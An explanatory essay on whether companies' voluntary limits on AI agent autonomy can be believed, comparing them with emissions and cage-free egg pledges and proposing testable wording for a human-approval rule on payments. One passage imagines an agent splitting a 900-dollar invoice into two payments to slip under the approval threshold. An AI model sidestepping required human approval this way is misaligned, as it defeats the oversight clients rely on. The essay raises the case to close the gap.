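# When a company's self-imposed limits on AI autonomy can be believed

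## What a voluntary limit on AI autonomy is, and why outsiders doubt it

A voluntary limit on AI autonomy is a company's public promise, not required by law, that its AI system will not take certain actions without human involvement. An insurer might promise that software will never refuse a claim, or a weapons maker that no weapon will choose its own target. A bookkeeping firm of 25 people might use an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, beyond answering questions) to pay the invoices of client shops. The firm might promise that no payment above 500 dollars, and none to a new payee, will go out until a named employee has seen the invoice and approved the payment.

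One of those shops would struggle to find out whether the firm keeps its word. The shop's bank statement shows that 740 dollars went to a wholesaler on Tuesday, but not whether anybody looked at the invoice first. The bank knows little more. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, a bank can hold the record of an AI agent's purchase and still not know what the shopper told the agent to buy. Watching for mistakes is also of limited help. An employee may well have approved a forged invoice that the agent paid, since forgeries fool people too, and the agent may have sent a whole year of correct payments without anyone checking them.

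The shop is an outsider, meaning anyone who must judge the promise without access to the company's systems. Most insurers, investors, journalists and regulators are outsiders too. The bookkeeping firm is a deployer, meaning it uses an AI system that someone else built. Its promise is credible if it gives an outsider good reason to expect the firm to keep it. Being credible is different from being believed, because people believe many promises without any grounds, and a careful firm may keep a promise that nobody believes.

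### What the limit limits

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that has to ask before every step has much less autonomy than a program that can only do sums but runs all day with nobody watching.

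Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, use two separate scales in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), one for what an agent can do and one for what the organisation allows. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing about the limit from a demonstration of the agent's skill. More reassuringly, the limit stays in place when the model improves, unless somebody decides to loosen it.

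*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes at least three ways that researchers grade autonomy: by the tasks the system can perform, by the role the AI plays towards its user, or by the role left to the user. The last suits a promise best, because the promise is about what a person will do. Feng and colleagues name their five levels by the user's role. In the table, the invoice examples are illustrations, and the products are ones that Feng and colleagues placed at each level in June 2025.

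| Level | The user's role | With invoices | Product at that level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk plans the payments; the agent fills in a form when asked | Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent split the pile, and the clerk can take over any payment midway | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and makes the payments, asking the clerk for advice on the way | Google's Gemini Deep Research, which compiles reports |
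| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and stops only for trouble or for payments that need a yes | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything; the clerk can read the log and switch it off | The AI Scientist, which automates research |

The bookkeeping firm's promise describes a Level 4 agent but is stricter than the Level 4 label alone. Feng and colleagues count any human or AI that makes the request as a "user", so one agent could approve another agent's payments and the pair would still fit Level 4. The words "named employee" in the firm's promise rule that out. The timing of approval also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines each level of its own six-level scale by the rights a system exercises without a human at the moment of action, so a general payment policy that a manager signed in March would not count as approval of the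 wholesaler's invoice in June.

Level 4 also has a known weakness, which is that approvers lose interest and start approving requests without checking them. Feng and colleagues list this among their open questions. It would matter a good deal in bookkeeping. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can combine in one identity the controls that a company took decades to build. The approving employee may be the last of those controls that still involves a second person.

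### Who writes the promise, and who can rewrite it

A promise like this can be unilateral, meaning that the company wrote the terms and can change them on its own. The bookkeeping firm's promise is unilateral, and so is a real one from the American insurer Lemonade (2021): "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims."

A company can also join a scheme run by its industry, such as Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's program for reducing chemical hazards. Among AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, plays a similar role. No single member can rewrite the common rules, though the members together can. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty governance measures for companies that run AI models under four scenarios, and finds industry self-regulation the weakest scenario. It is the only one that blocks any measure outright, and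 the three measures it blocks all need an outside verifier. This result follows partly from the scenario's assumption that no independent certifier exists, so it may not hold for an industry scheme that brings one in.

Governments also run voluntary programmes, in which they write the terms and companies decide whether to sign. These programmes vary widely in enforcement. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments on AI safety, security and trust from 15 companies, and Apple followed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor these commitments. In the 1990s, by contrast, Denmark refunded nearly all of certain green taxes to energy-intensive firms that signed an energy-efficiency agreement, and firms that did not follow through had to repay the money.

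An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, describes the Danish case and groups company promises and industry schemes as "unilateral", since business sets the terms in both. For autonomy limits it is better to separate them, because a company can change its own promise at any time, while a member of an industry association has to persuade its competitors first. Industry schemes are voluntary programmes, as are those run by governments and non-profits. Each has common rules, and companies can choose whether to join.

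### Kept now, and kept later

For any of these promises, an outsider needs to find out whether the company is keeping the limit now, and whether the limit will still be in force, and still mean the same, after it has become burdensome to keep. A limit is durable if it will last in this way. Evidence about whether a company is keeping a limit now is surprisingly little help in judging whether the limit is durable, because many limits place almost no burden on companies when they adopt them.

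A company that does not yet trust its AI agent gives up very little by promising to keep a person in charge of it. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports on a survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60 percent said that their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based work, and only 12 percent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. These are mostly internal restrictions, not public promises. Keeping a promise of human control means giving up more once the agent has gone a year without an error, the firm has three times as many client shops, and the employee who approves payments has become the slowest part of the business.

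By then the firm may also have respectable advice in favor of loosening its limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action in the long chains that agents now carry out, and recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, rather than fixing autonomy levels permanently. This is sensible, but it makes a promise harder to judge, because the company decides from its own records whether the agent has become reliable, and does so when a yes would save it money. If the firm announces that it is raising its limit from 500 dollars to 5,000, it has at least openly replaced one promise with another. It is worse if the firm loosens the limit in practice without changing the wording.

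### What the company sees and the outsider does not

The company holds the logs, and an outsider sees at most the company's account of them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows three conditions for accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens: somebody can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. The client shop can impose a weak consequence by taking its business elsewhere, but it will only do so if it learns of a breach, and it cannot observe one itself.

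Public documents don't always show whether a company has kept its commitments. When Wang and colleagues scored the companies that had signed the White House commitments, they gave a point only where a company's own publications showed that it had done what it promised. On protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model, 11 of 16 companies scored zero. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that scored zero broke its promise or guards its weights well but, for security reasons, doesn't say how.

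A deployer cannot see everything either. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 entries on safety. For agents that automate business workflows, two thirds of the entries were empty. The researchers did not test the agents, so developers may have done good safety work that they did not publish. Once a company has switched them on, business agents often run at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a change in a database. In one such product, HubSpot's Breeze, human approval is the default setting when a customer sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product in which neither the platform nor its business customer can fully see the other's part. The bookkeeping firm could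 therefore break its promise without knowing it and honestly report that it had kept it.

Outsiders also doubt these promises because a firm that means to keep one and a firm that does not can publish the same sentence equally easily. Only a costly signal could distinguish them, meaning a statement or act that a company intending to break its promise would lose too much by imitating. Even a published promise can leave its meaning open to dispute, as Lemonade's did. Fortune (2021) reported that the company published it amid an uproar over a post about how it analysed customers' claim videos. A spokesperson quoted in Mind Matters (2021) then said that Lemonade's chatbot, AI Jim, could reject claims "based on rules", and that this did not count as AI rejecting them. On that reading the company may have kept its promise perfectly, though a customer whose claim a chatbot had just rejected, with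 no person involved, might have disagreed.

Companies can also rewrite their promises after publishing them. The metadata for Lemonade's web page shows a last edit in January 2023, twenty months after the company posted the page. Nothing suggests that the edit changed the promise, but the page does not list its changes, so a customer cannot tell from it whether the wording is the same as in 2021.

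### Environmental pledges, and how far the comparison goes

Autonomy limits are too new to have much of a track record, but voluntary environmental pledges have a long one. From the early 1990s, companies in the United States, Europe and Japan joined voluntary programmes in large numbers, mostly to control pollution that no regulation yet covered. Like autonomy limits, these pledges are public promises that cost money to keep, made by companies that know more about their own conduct than anyone else does, to an audience that mostly cannot check it. The characteristic failure is called greenwashing, which means giving a better impression of environmental conduct than the facts support.

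Researchers have also measured results, sometimes by comparing participants with similar firms that stayed out. When they did this for Climate Wise, an American programme on greenhouse gases, they found little or no effect on fuel use, slightly higher electricity use, and no detectable effect after two years, according to Resources. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that because voluntary climate commitments have often achieved little, the same approach may be inadequate for governing AI. That caution is warranted because the promises made in the two fields differ, and the differences do not all favour the same conclusion. The incentives therefore carry over to AI better than the measured effects do.

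Many environmental pledges are gradual targets with a date. The 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency began in 1991, aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 level by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. An autonomy limit is a standing prohibition with no baseline or deadline, so a company has less room to choose figures that flatter it. German industry had met most of its 1995 climate commitments by 2000, five years early. But cement makers, the one industry with enough historical data for a check, had improved their fuel efficiency only about as fast as in the previous two decades, so they had met a target by carrying on as usual. A prohibition can also be empty, if it forbids something the company never wanted to do, but a single unapproved payment of 740 dollars breaks the bookkeeping firm's promise whatever happened in earlier years. The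 advantage of a target is that somebody has to report a number on a set date. A prohibition has no such date, and ten thousand approved payments do not prove that there was no unapproved one.

Outsiders can sometimes measure pollution themselves, and any customer could see at the counter that McDonald's had replaced its foam boxes with paper. Customers can't see an approval step inside a company's software. Even public data, though, did not settle whether environmental programmes worked. A public register listed releases of the chemicals in the 33/50 programme, yet researchers disagreed about the programme's effect. Several studies linked participation to lower releases, but a later one, which left out two chemicals that an international treaty already regulated, found that participation led to higher releases. Approvals are easier to record than pollution. Software can log every payment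 with the approver's name and the time at almost no cost, so a checker (a person or body outside the company that tests whether it keeps the promise) could examine a whole year of payments rather than a sample. But the log shows only that an employee clicked to approve a payment, not whether she had seen the invoice.

The last difference is that an AI agent changes faster than a cement works. It can have a new model, new tools and new default settings within months, and any of these may remove an approval step without anybody deciding to break a promise. For this reason, Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify an agent's autonomy level and that the certificate lapse when the agent or its surroundings change. Evidence about an AI product therefore becomes outdated sooner than evidence about a factory, but new evidence also arrives sooner. The bookkeeping firm's agent pays invoices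 every working day, so a checker could catch a breach within weeks, whereas the German targets of 1995 were not due until 2005. Repairs are also quicker. A manufacturer that misses an emissions target can blame the late arrival of a new kiln, perhaps truthfully, but a firm that has let an approval step lapse can often restore it by changing a setting.

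## Starting from how often voluntary pledges are kept

A client shop can estimate how likely the bookkeeping firm is to keep its limit by starting with the follow-through rate for voluntary pledges, which is the share of pledges due by a given date that companies met. The shop can then raise or lower that estimate once it knows how the firm worded its limit, who checks it and what the firm would lose by breaking it.

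Nobody appears to have counted how many companies have set limits on AI autonomy and still keep them, so a starting estimate of how often such limits are kept has to come from other promises.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

The most thorough count of how often companies keep voluntary pledges concerns greenhouse gas emissions. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set themselves emissions targets for 2020. They took the targets from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), the largest collection of companies' climate disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80 percent of either the company's own emissions or those from the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

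Of the companies, 633 (60.8 percent) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8.5 percent) reported failing. The other 320 (30.7 percent) never reported an outcome, and their pledges can be called disappeared pledges. A typical company in this group might announce its target in 2016, report progress for two years, and leave the target out of its disclosures from 2019 onwards.

The obvious weakness is that companies reported their own results. Jiang and colleagues compared these results with other emissions data the companies had disclosed, and found that those admitting failure had cut their emissions less than those claiming success. This makes the categories believable for the group, though not for any single company. The sorting rules were also fairly generous. A company counted as a success if it met one target and another disappeared, or if it reported reaching its target in 2018 and then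 said no more about it. The second rule is reasonable for a target, which only has to be reached once, but the bookkeeping firm has to keep checking its payments, so checks made two years ago wouldn't show that it is keeping its commitment today.

The companies were not typical either. All of them had chosen to report to CDP and to set a target, and they had higher market values and better environmental performance than other companies reporting to CDP. Jiang and colleagues excluded any company that stopped reporting altogether, reasoning that an unrelated business event had probably caused it. Ordinary companies may well do worse than 61 percent, and nobody knows how firms of 25 people do.

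The targets fell due in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Factory closures reduce emissions, so the pandemic may have helped some companies meet targets they would otherwise have missed. It may also have delayed equipment that others needed. Jiang and colleagues accept that the pandemic may have affected the outcomes, but the size of the effect can't be determined from their figures. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappeared targets, however, because only 15 percent of the companies with such targets stopped reporting on them in 2020.

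### What to do with the pledges that disappeared

Companies kept about nine targets in ten if those 320 companies are excluded, and about six in ten if they are counted as having missed their targets. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Lu, Kim and Jiang noted that only 721 of the 1,041 companies had reported an outcome.

| Treatment of the 320 disappeared targets | Calculation | Follow-through rate |
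|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| Count them all as missed | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |
| Count 36.8 percent of them as met | 751 of 1,041 | 72% |
| Count them all as met | 953 of 1,041 | 92% |

The third row includes an estimate of how many of the 320 companies met their targets. Some of these companies had an absolute target, meaning a fixed cut in total emissions rather than a cut per unit of output. For those, Jiang and colleagues compared the emissions each company disclosed for 2020 with the target it had stopped mentioning, and found that 63.2 percent would have missed. If the same share holds for all 320, about 118 would have met their targets, which brings the total to 751. Nobody has checked whether it holds for targets per unit of output.

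So silence is a bad sign on average, but it is not proof of failure. Jiang and colleagues think the silent companies include some that quietly dropped a target they were going to miss and others that replaced theirs with a more ambitious one for a later year.

The 72 percent is probably the closest estimate of how often companies cut emissions as much as they had promised. An outsider judging a new promise should still start from 61 percent, because that is how often a company both kept its promise and reported doing so, and an outsider can't rely on an outcome that is never reported. The 88 percent shows only that companies that report on a promise have usually kept it. A company that quotes a rate like this for its own industry leaves out the promises with no reported outcome, which are the ones that should worry its customers.

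### Companies gained from promising and lost little by failing

The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Companies acknowledged falling short in 26 of these reports, and used a plain word such as "failed" or "missed" in only 16. The press covered the failures of three of the 88 companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three had already admitted them. The researchers found no articles about the disappeared targets.

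The researchers then looked for penalties in share prices and trading volumes around the dates when results came out, and afterwards in the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of media coverage and the environmental scores given by rating agencies. The companies that failed did not do significantly worse than those that succeeded on any of these measures, except that companies failing at unambitious targets got lower environmental scores from MSCI, one of the rating agencies. The study covered only 88 failures, so it could have missed a small penalty but was unlikely to miss a large one.

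Announcing a target, however, brought companies more favourable media coverage and higher environmental scores, although share prices did not move. A company could therefore benefit as soon as it made the promise, years before anyone could know whether it would keep it. Companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records, as one would expect if companies had learned that announcing a target required little of them. The evidence doesn't establish that this was the reason. If it was, and if limits on AI autonomy become fashionable, companies that adopt them later will deserve less trust than those that adopted them early.

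FedEx and Kraft Heinz may have suffered more for their failures. In the days around the articles reporting those failures, their shares did 4.2 and 5.8 percent worse, respectively, than the market's movements would have predicted, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are very little evidence, but if the pattern is real, it is perverse, because the companies that suffered were the ones honest enough to admit they had failed.

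### Cage-free eggs, before and after 2025

Food companies have had a much better record on eggs, at least until recently. Over the past decade, animal-welfare groups have persuaded thousands of restaurants, manufacturers and grocers to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of these groups, found that by July 2025 companies had met 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The count covered 1,147 companies (Food Processing, *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*).

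This 92 percent is comparable to the 61 percent for emissions, not to the 88 percent. The Open Wing Alliance (2022) sorted pledges into those companies had fulfilled, those they had partly fulfilled, and those on which they had published nothing, and calculated percentages over all three groups. If it still counts this way, companies that publish nothing lower the rate.

The people who count how many pledges are kept also campaigned for them, so they have a reason to advertise success, but also a reason to expose any company that cheats. Their checks vary in strength. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, explains that a company has fulfilled its pledge once it publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Campaigners confirm this through outside audits, by asking the company's suppliers, or from the company's own publications, which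 amounts to taking its word for it.

A more serious problem is that every company counts once, however many eggs it buys. Readers commenting on Betts (2025), an online post announcing the result, pointed out that if big buyers break their promises more often than small ones, the 92 percent figure overstates the benefit to hens. Another complaint was that the alliance had collected its figures up to April in one year and up to July in the next, which gave companies three more months to catch up. Betts replied that workload had caused the delay and that April's figures would also have shown an improvement.

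The complaint about size mattered because supermarkets sell more than half of all American eggs, and many of the largest had set their deadlines for 2025, just outside the period the 92 percent figure covers. According to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026), Costco, Trader Joe's and BJ's had mostly kept their pledges by March 2026. Walmart, Kroger and Publix were far behind, and Albertsons, ALDI, Wegmans and H-E-B were not publishing their progress.

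Some companies changed their pledges well before the deadline. Kroger pledged in 2016 to go cage-free by 2025, but in 2022 it lowered the target to 70 percent by 2030 (Greene, 2026, *Outrage Grows in Chicago and Atlanta as Kroger Faces Backlash*). Walmart blamed customers and suppliers for not keeping pace, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In Canada, every major grocer made the same pledge through the national retail council in 2016. Two months before the deadline, none had fulfilled it (Bohrson, 2025, *Mercy For Animals releases report showing Canadian retailers failing*).

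Over a thousand pledges, about 40 percent of the world total, had a deadline in 2025. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had met 64 percent of all pledges due by 2025, compared with 93 percent of those due by 2024. If 1,147 pledges were due by 2024 and another 1,000 in 2025, then companies had met about 1,374 in total, including about 1,067 of the older ones. That leaves roughly 307 of the 1,000 pledges due in 2025, or three in ten. This figure is rough, and it will have risen since, because February was only two months after the deadline and the alliance counts companies that finish late.

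In August 2025 Sarfas wrote that the record to date boded well. That was a natural conclusion from 92 percent, but it was wrong, probably because the companies that chose early deadlines were those that found the change easiest. Anyone judging autonomy limits by their first few years will face the same problem, since many limits are easy to keep at first.

Campaigners' reports from later in 2026 name companies that broke their cage-free pledges but do not give a new overall rate of pledges kept. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) splits its findings by sector. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists Hershey, Danone and Campbell's among the food manufacturers that kept their pledges. Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods missed the 2025 deadline, stopped reporting and took their policies down.

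Elsewhere, companies kept their cage-free egg pledges only where it was easiest. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, compares ten multinationals' own figures by region. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 percent of its American hotels met its pledge in 2025, but none in Greater China did. Unilever reported 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7 percent. It has said it will end its commitment to reach 100 percent globally. The Open Wing Alliance had praised Unilever's efforts the year before.

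### What AI companies have shown of their promises

AI companies have their own short record of keeping pledges, though those pledges were much broader than a limit on autonomy. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

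The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed a year after the first group. The worst subject was the security of model weights, at 17 percent. (Wang and colleagues also print 22.9 percent for this in one place, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure.)

The 53 percent score may understate or overstate the share of promises kept. A low score, such as the one for model weights, may mean only that companies did not disclose what they did, and just one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required disclosure. Scores can also be too high. Marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them had the highest average, 92.2 percent, but half the companies made no models that generate either, and many of those companies earned their points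 by having nothing to mark. The average among the eight that did make such models was 83.9 percent.

No newer scoring of these promises seems to have appeared in 2026. Work since Wang and colleagues' study mostly grades the promises as written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks. It takes these documents at face value, and warns that this may overrate a company that promises a lot and does little. Its example is xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the document that would normally contain them. Rost grades the design of AI companies' voluntary commitments on six dimensions and finds them failing on four and strained on the other two. Neither work measures how often companies keep their pledges.

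Follow-through on one promise can be counted. In May 2024, twenty companies at a summit in Seoul promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not done so, a follow-through rate of 60 percent. No company could have kept this promise out of public view, because the promise was to publish. Twenty companies is a small sample, though, and writing a document once is much easier than keeping a person in charge of payments for years.

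### Why eggs did better than emissions, for a while

If we count unreported outcomes as failures, companies kept 92 percent of the early egg pledges and met 61 percent of the emissions targets. Several differences between the two might explain this gap, but no study has separated their effects.

It may help that an egg pledge is a yes-or-no promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The same campaigners have also asked companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge about chickens raised for meat that has five parts, including more space, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had met 6 percent of these pledges due by 2025, far below the rate for egg pledges, and that 76 percent of the companies concerned had published nothing about their progress. Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the chicken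 pledge is also newer and slower-growing birds cost more to raise.

Egg pledges are also easier for outsiders to check than emissions targets. A shopper can read the carton and a campaigner can ring the supplier, but a company's emissions appear mainly in its own accounts. Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose greenhouse gas emissions got more press coverage met their targets more often and let fewer disappear, which fits the idea that visibility matters. If it does, the bookkeeping firm's promise is more like an emissions target than an egg pledge, because customers can't see approvals.

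Some pledges also have campaigners who keep up the pressure when a company delays. At the end of 2024 the grocery group Ahold Delhaize, owner of Food Lion and Stop & Shop, moved its deadline from 2025 to 2032. According to Vox, activists spent the following year protesting at its headquarters near Amsterdam and buying Super Bowl advertisements in New England. In March 2026 the company kept the new deadline but agreed to set targets every two years and report its progress annually. Most of the 88 companies that missed their emissions targets did not get even a newspaper article, and a similar campaign over invoices seems unlikely.

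New laws may also have helped companies keep their egg pledges. The European Union banned the barest kind of cage in 2012, and ten American states have banned such cages or restricted the sale of eggs from them. A company that sells only in those places can keep part of its pledge by obeying the law, and IHG's figures do include hotels in regulated markets. By February 2026 companies had met 70 percent of the egg pledges due in Europe, compared with 38 to 62 percent in other regions. For emissions, however, companies met fewer targets in countries that put a price on carbon or required environmental disclosure, because more of the targets there disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies are more tempted to stop mentioning a target where failing is more embarrassing. They also allow that companies elsewhere may be reporting successes of lower quality.

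The gap has nearly closed, which is a problem for all four explanations. With the 2025 deadlines included, the rate for eggs is 64 percent, three points above the rate for emissions. In 2025 an egg pledge was still a yes-or-no promise, cartons still had labels, and the campaigners and most of the laws were still there. The main change was that the companies that had to deliver now included the big grocers. Companies blamed bird flu and high egg prices, which may be part of the reason, though Vox points out that some of their competitors managed to deliver in the same market. The simplest reading is that the earlier 92 percent rate came from companies that were willing to keep their pledges.

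### A starting estimate for the bookkeeping firm

A sensible starting estimate is that about six in ten voluntary pledges are kept. The rate was 61 percent for emissions targets, 64 percent for egg pledges once the hard deadlines had arrived, and 60 percent for the promise made in Seoul. These rates are so close partly by luck. The same kind of counting gives 6 percent for the chicken pledge and 92 percent for the early egg pledges, so the shop should change its estimate a lot once it knows more about the particular promise.

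The estimate also needs to specify a period of time, because the bookkeeping firm's limit has no end date. Suppose the firm has a 90 percent chance of getting through any one year without a breach. If the years were independent, its chance of getting through five would be 59 percent (0.9^5), and its chance of getting through ten would be 35 percent. Real years are not independent, since firms tend to keep good routines, and those that have begun to cut corners tend to cut more. Even so, a shop signing a one-year contract can reasonably be more hopeful than an insurer that expects to cover the firm for ten years.

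## Wording the limit so that a breach can be recognised

The White House commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria to score them. They recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. The bookkeeping firm's promise is a fair start because it sets a figure of 500 dollars and requires a named employee to have seen the invoice. But an agent could still get around the promise in several ways without clearly breaking it.

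American health insurers have made a similar promise about much larger sums. Many treatments need prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must agree in advance to pay. In June 2025, after public anger about refusals, dozens of insurers made six commitments, announced by CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare. AHIP and BCBSA's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state regulators by the two main insurers' associations, lists one of them under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals". The insurers promise that "a licensed and qualified clinician" will review every refusal of prior authorization based on medical necessity.

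The table sets a vague version of each clause in the bookkeeping firm's promise beside one that a client shop could test.

| Choice | Vague wording | Testable wording | What the shop could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | "AI never makes important payments alone" | "Without approval, software may only pay invoices within the limits below. Every other movement of a client's money needs approval." | Whether each line on its bank statement is a small invoice or has an approval |
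| Threshold | "Large or unusual payments" | "Approval is needed if the whole invoice exceeds $500, if the payment takes the payee's seven-day total above $500, or if the client has never paid that bank account." | The totals on its own statement and invoices |
| Approver | "Our team" | "One of two employees whose names the client has, and who did not enter the bill" | Whether that person remembers the payment |
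| What the approver has seen | "Reviews the payment" | "Has opened the invoice and compared its payee, amount and account number with the payment" | The log, and the results of tests with false invoices |
| Systems | "Our AI" | "Any software acting for us, including a supplier's or subcontractor's" | Any payment on the statement, whichever company's software sent it |
| Exceptions | "Except in urgent cases" | "None. If neither employee is available, the payment waits." | Payments made while both were away |
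| Dates | "Going forward" | "From 1 January to 31 December 2027, with a review on 1 October" | Whether the limit applied on a given day |
| Breach | "We take lapses seriously" | "One payment without this approval is a breach, even if the client owed the money." | A single payment with no matching approval |

### Which payments the limit covers

The first clause lists what the agent may do alone and leaves everything else to a person. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an agent's limits in much the same way, using the example of a compliance agent that may flag a suspicious transaction or file a report, but may not approve a loan. When an agent gains a new ability, such as issuing refunds, a list of forbidden actions goes out of date, but a list of permitted actions excludes the new ability until somebody adds it.

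The insurers' promise has a gap of this kind. It covers refusals before treatment, but it doesn't prevent an insurer from approving care and then refusing to pay for it. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* describes a New York woman whose insurer approved her stay at a treatment centre and then did not pay, leaving her with a bill for more than 12,000 dollars. The insurer said that the care she received did not match what it had authorised.

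### A 900-dollar invoice in two halves

Suppose the firm had written only that no payment above 500 dollars would go out without approval. A wholesaler that the shop has used for years sends an invoice for 900 dollars, and the agent pays 450 on Monday and 450 on Tuesday. Neither payment exceeds 500 dollars, so the firm has technically kept its promise, even though no employee has seen the invoice. This can happen without anyone planning it. The wholesaler may accept instalments, or the agent may have found that small payments go out at once while large ones wait for a clerk.

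Applying the threshold to the whole invoice stops this trick, but the wholesaler, or somebody posing as the wholesaler, could send two invoices for 450 dollars each. The draft therefore also limits the total paid to one payee over seven days. Both rules are needed, because an agent under only the weekly rule could pay half of the 900 dollars and then the other half eight days later.

The weekly rule would require a clerk to approve even routine purchases. A café that buys bread for 120 dollars every weekday spends 600 dollars in any seven days, so every delivery from the first Friday onwards would need approval. The firm could agree a higher weekly limit with the café for its baker, provided it writes the limit down.

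Tuan and Sanyal test numerical limits with cases just above and just below them. Here that would mean trying invoices for 499, 500 and 501 dollars, and then the 900-dollar invoice split into two halves. They also report a failure that shows why the draft identifies payees by bank account. An agent they were trialling at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An agent that recognises payees by name could make similar mistakes. It would also treat a familiar supplier with a new account number as an old payee, which would help a fraudster.

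A number makes a promise testable only if everyone knows what it counts. In a letter to state legislators, Tuffin (2025), the president of AHIP, promised that in 2027 insurers would answer at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time. In the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care*, the association's head described this as 80 percent of *requests*. If an insurer approves 90 requests out of 100, Tuffin's version requires 72 real-time answers and the other requires 80. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* points out that the insurers also did not define "real time".

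### Who approves, and whose software counts

In the letter, Tuffin promised review by "medical professionals", a looser term than the "licensed and qualified clinician" in the 2026 presentation. A patient could look up a clinician's licence, but only with the clinician's name. The National Health Law Program notes that no standard requires insurers to disclose who decides. The American Hospital Association wants every refusal to include the reviewer's national identification number and specialty code. It also wants reviewers to be doctors who are free to overturn the proposed refusal. A small firm can easily do the equivalent by giving clients the names of its approvers.

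The approver also needs a document to check. Rent, taxes and subscriptions often come without an invoice, so the firm should specify a substitute, such as the lease or the tax notice. Otherwise it will either stop making those payments or make them under an unwritten exception.

The phrase "our AI" is risky because a company can dispute both words. Lemonade's spokesperson disputed "AI" when defending its rule-based chatbot, an argument that the word "software" avoids. A firm that hires a subcontractor could dispute "our" by arguing that the subcontractor's agent is not its own. The insurers' wording is better because it covers the refusal itself, whoever prepares it.

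Suppliers can also change how approval works. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans would by default use an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action. Claude Code is its coding agent, and customers can set a different default. A firm whose promise covers its suppliers' software has to notice such a change and, if necessary, reverse it, because the supplier's update does not excuse a breach.

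### Exceptions, dates and breaches

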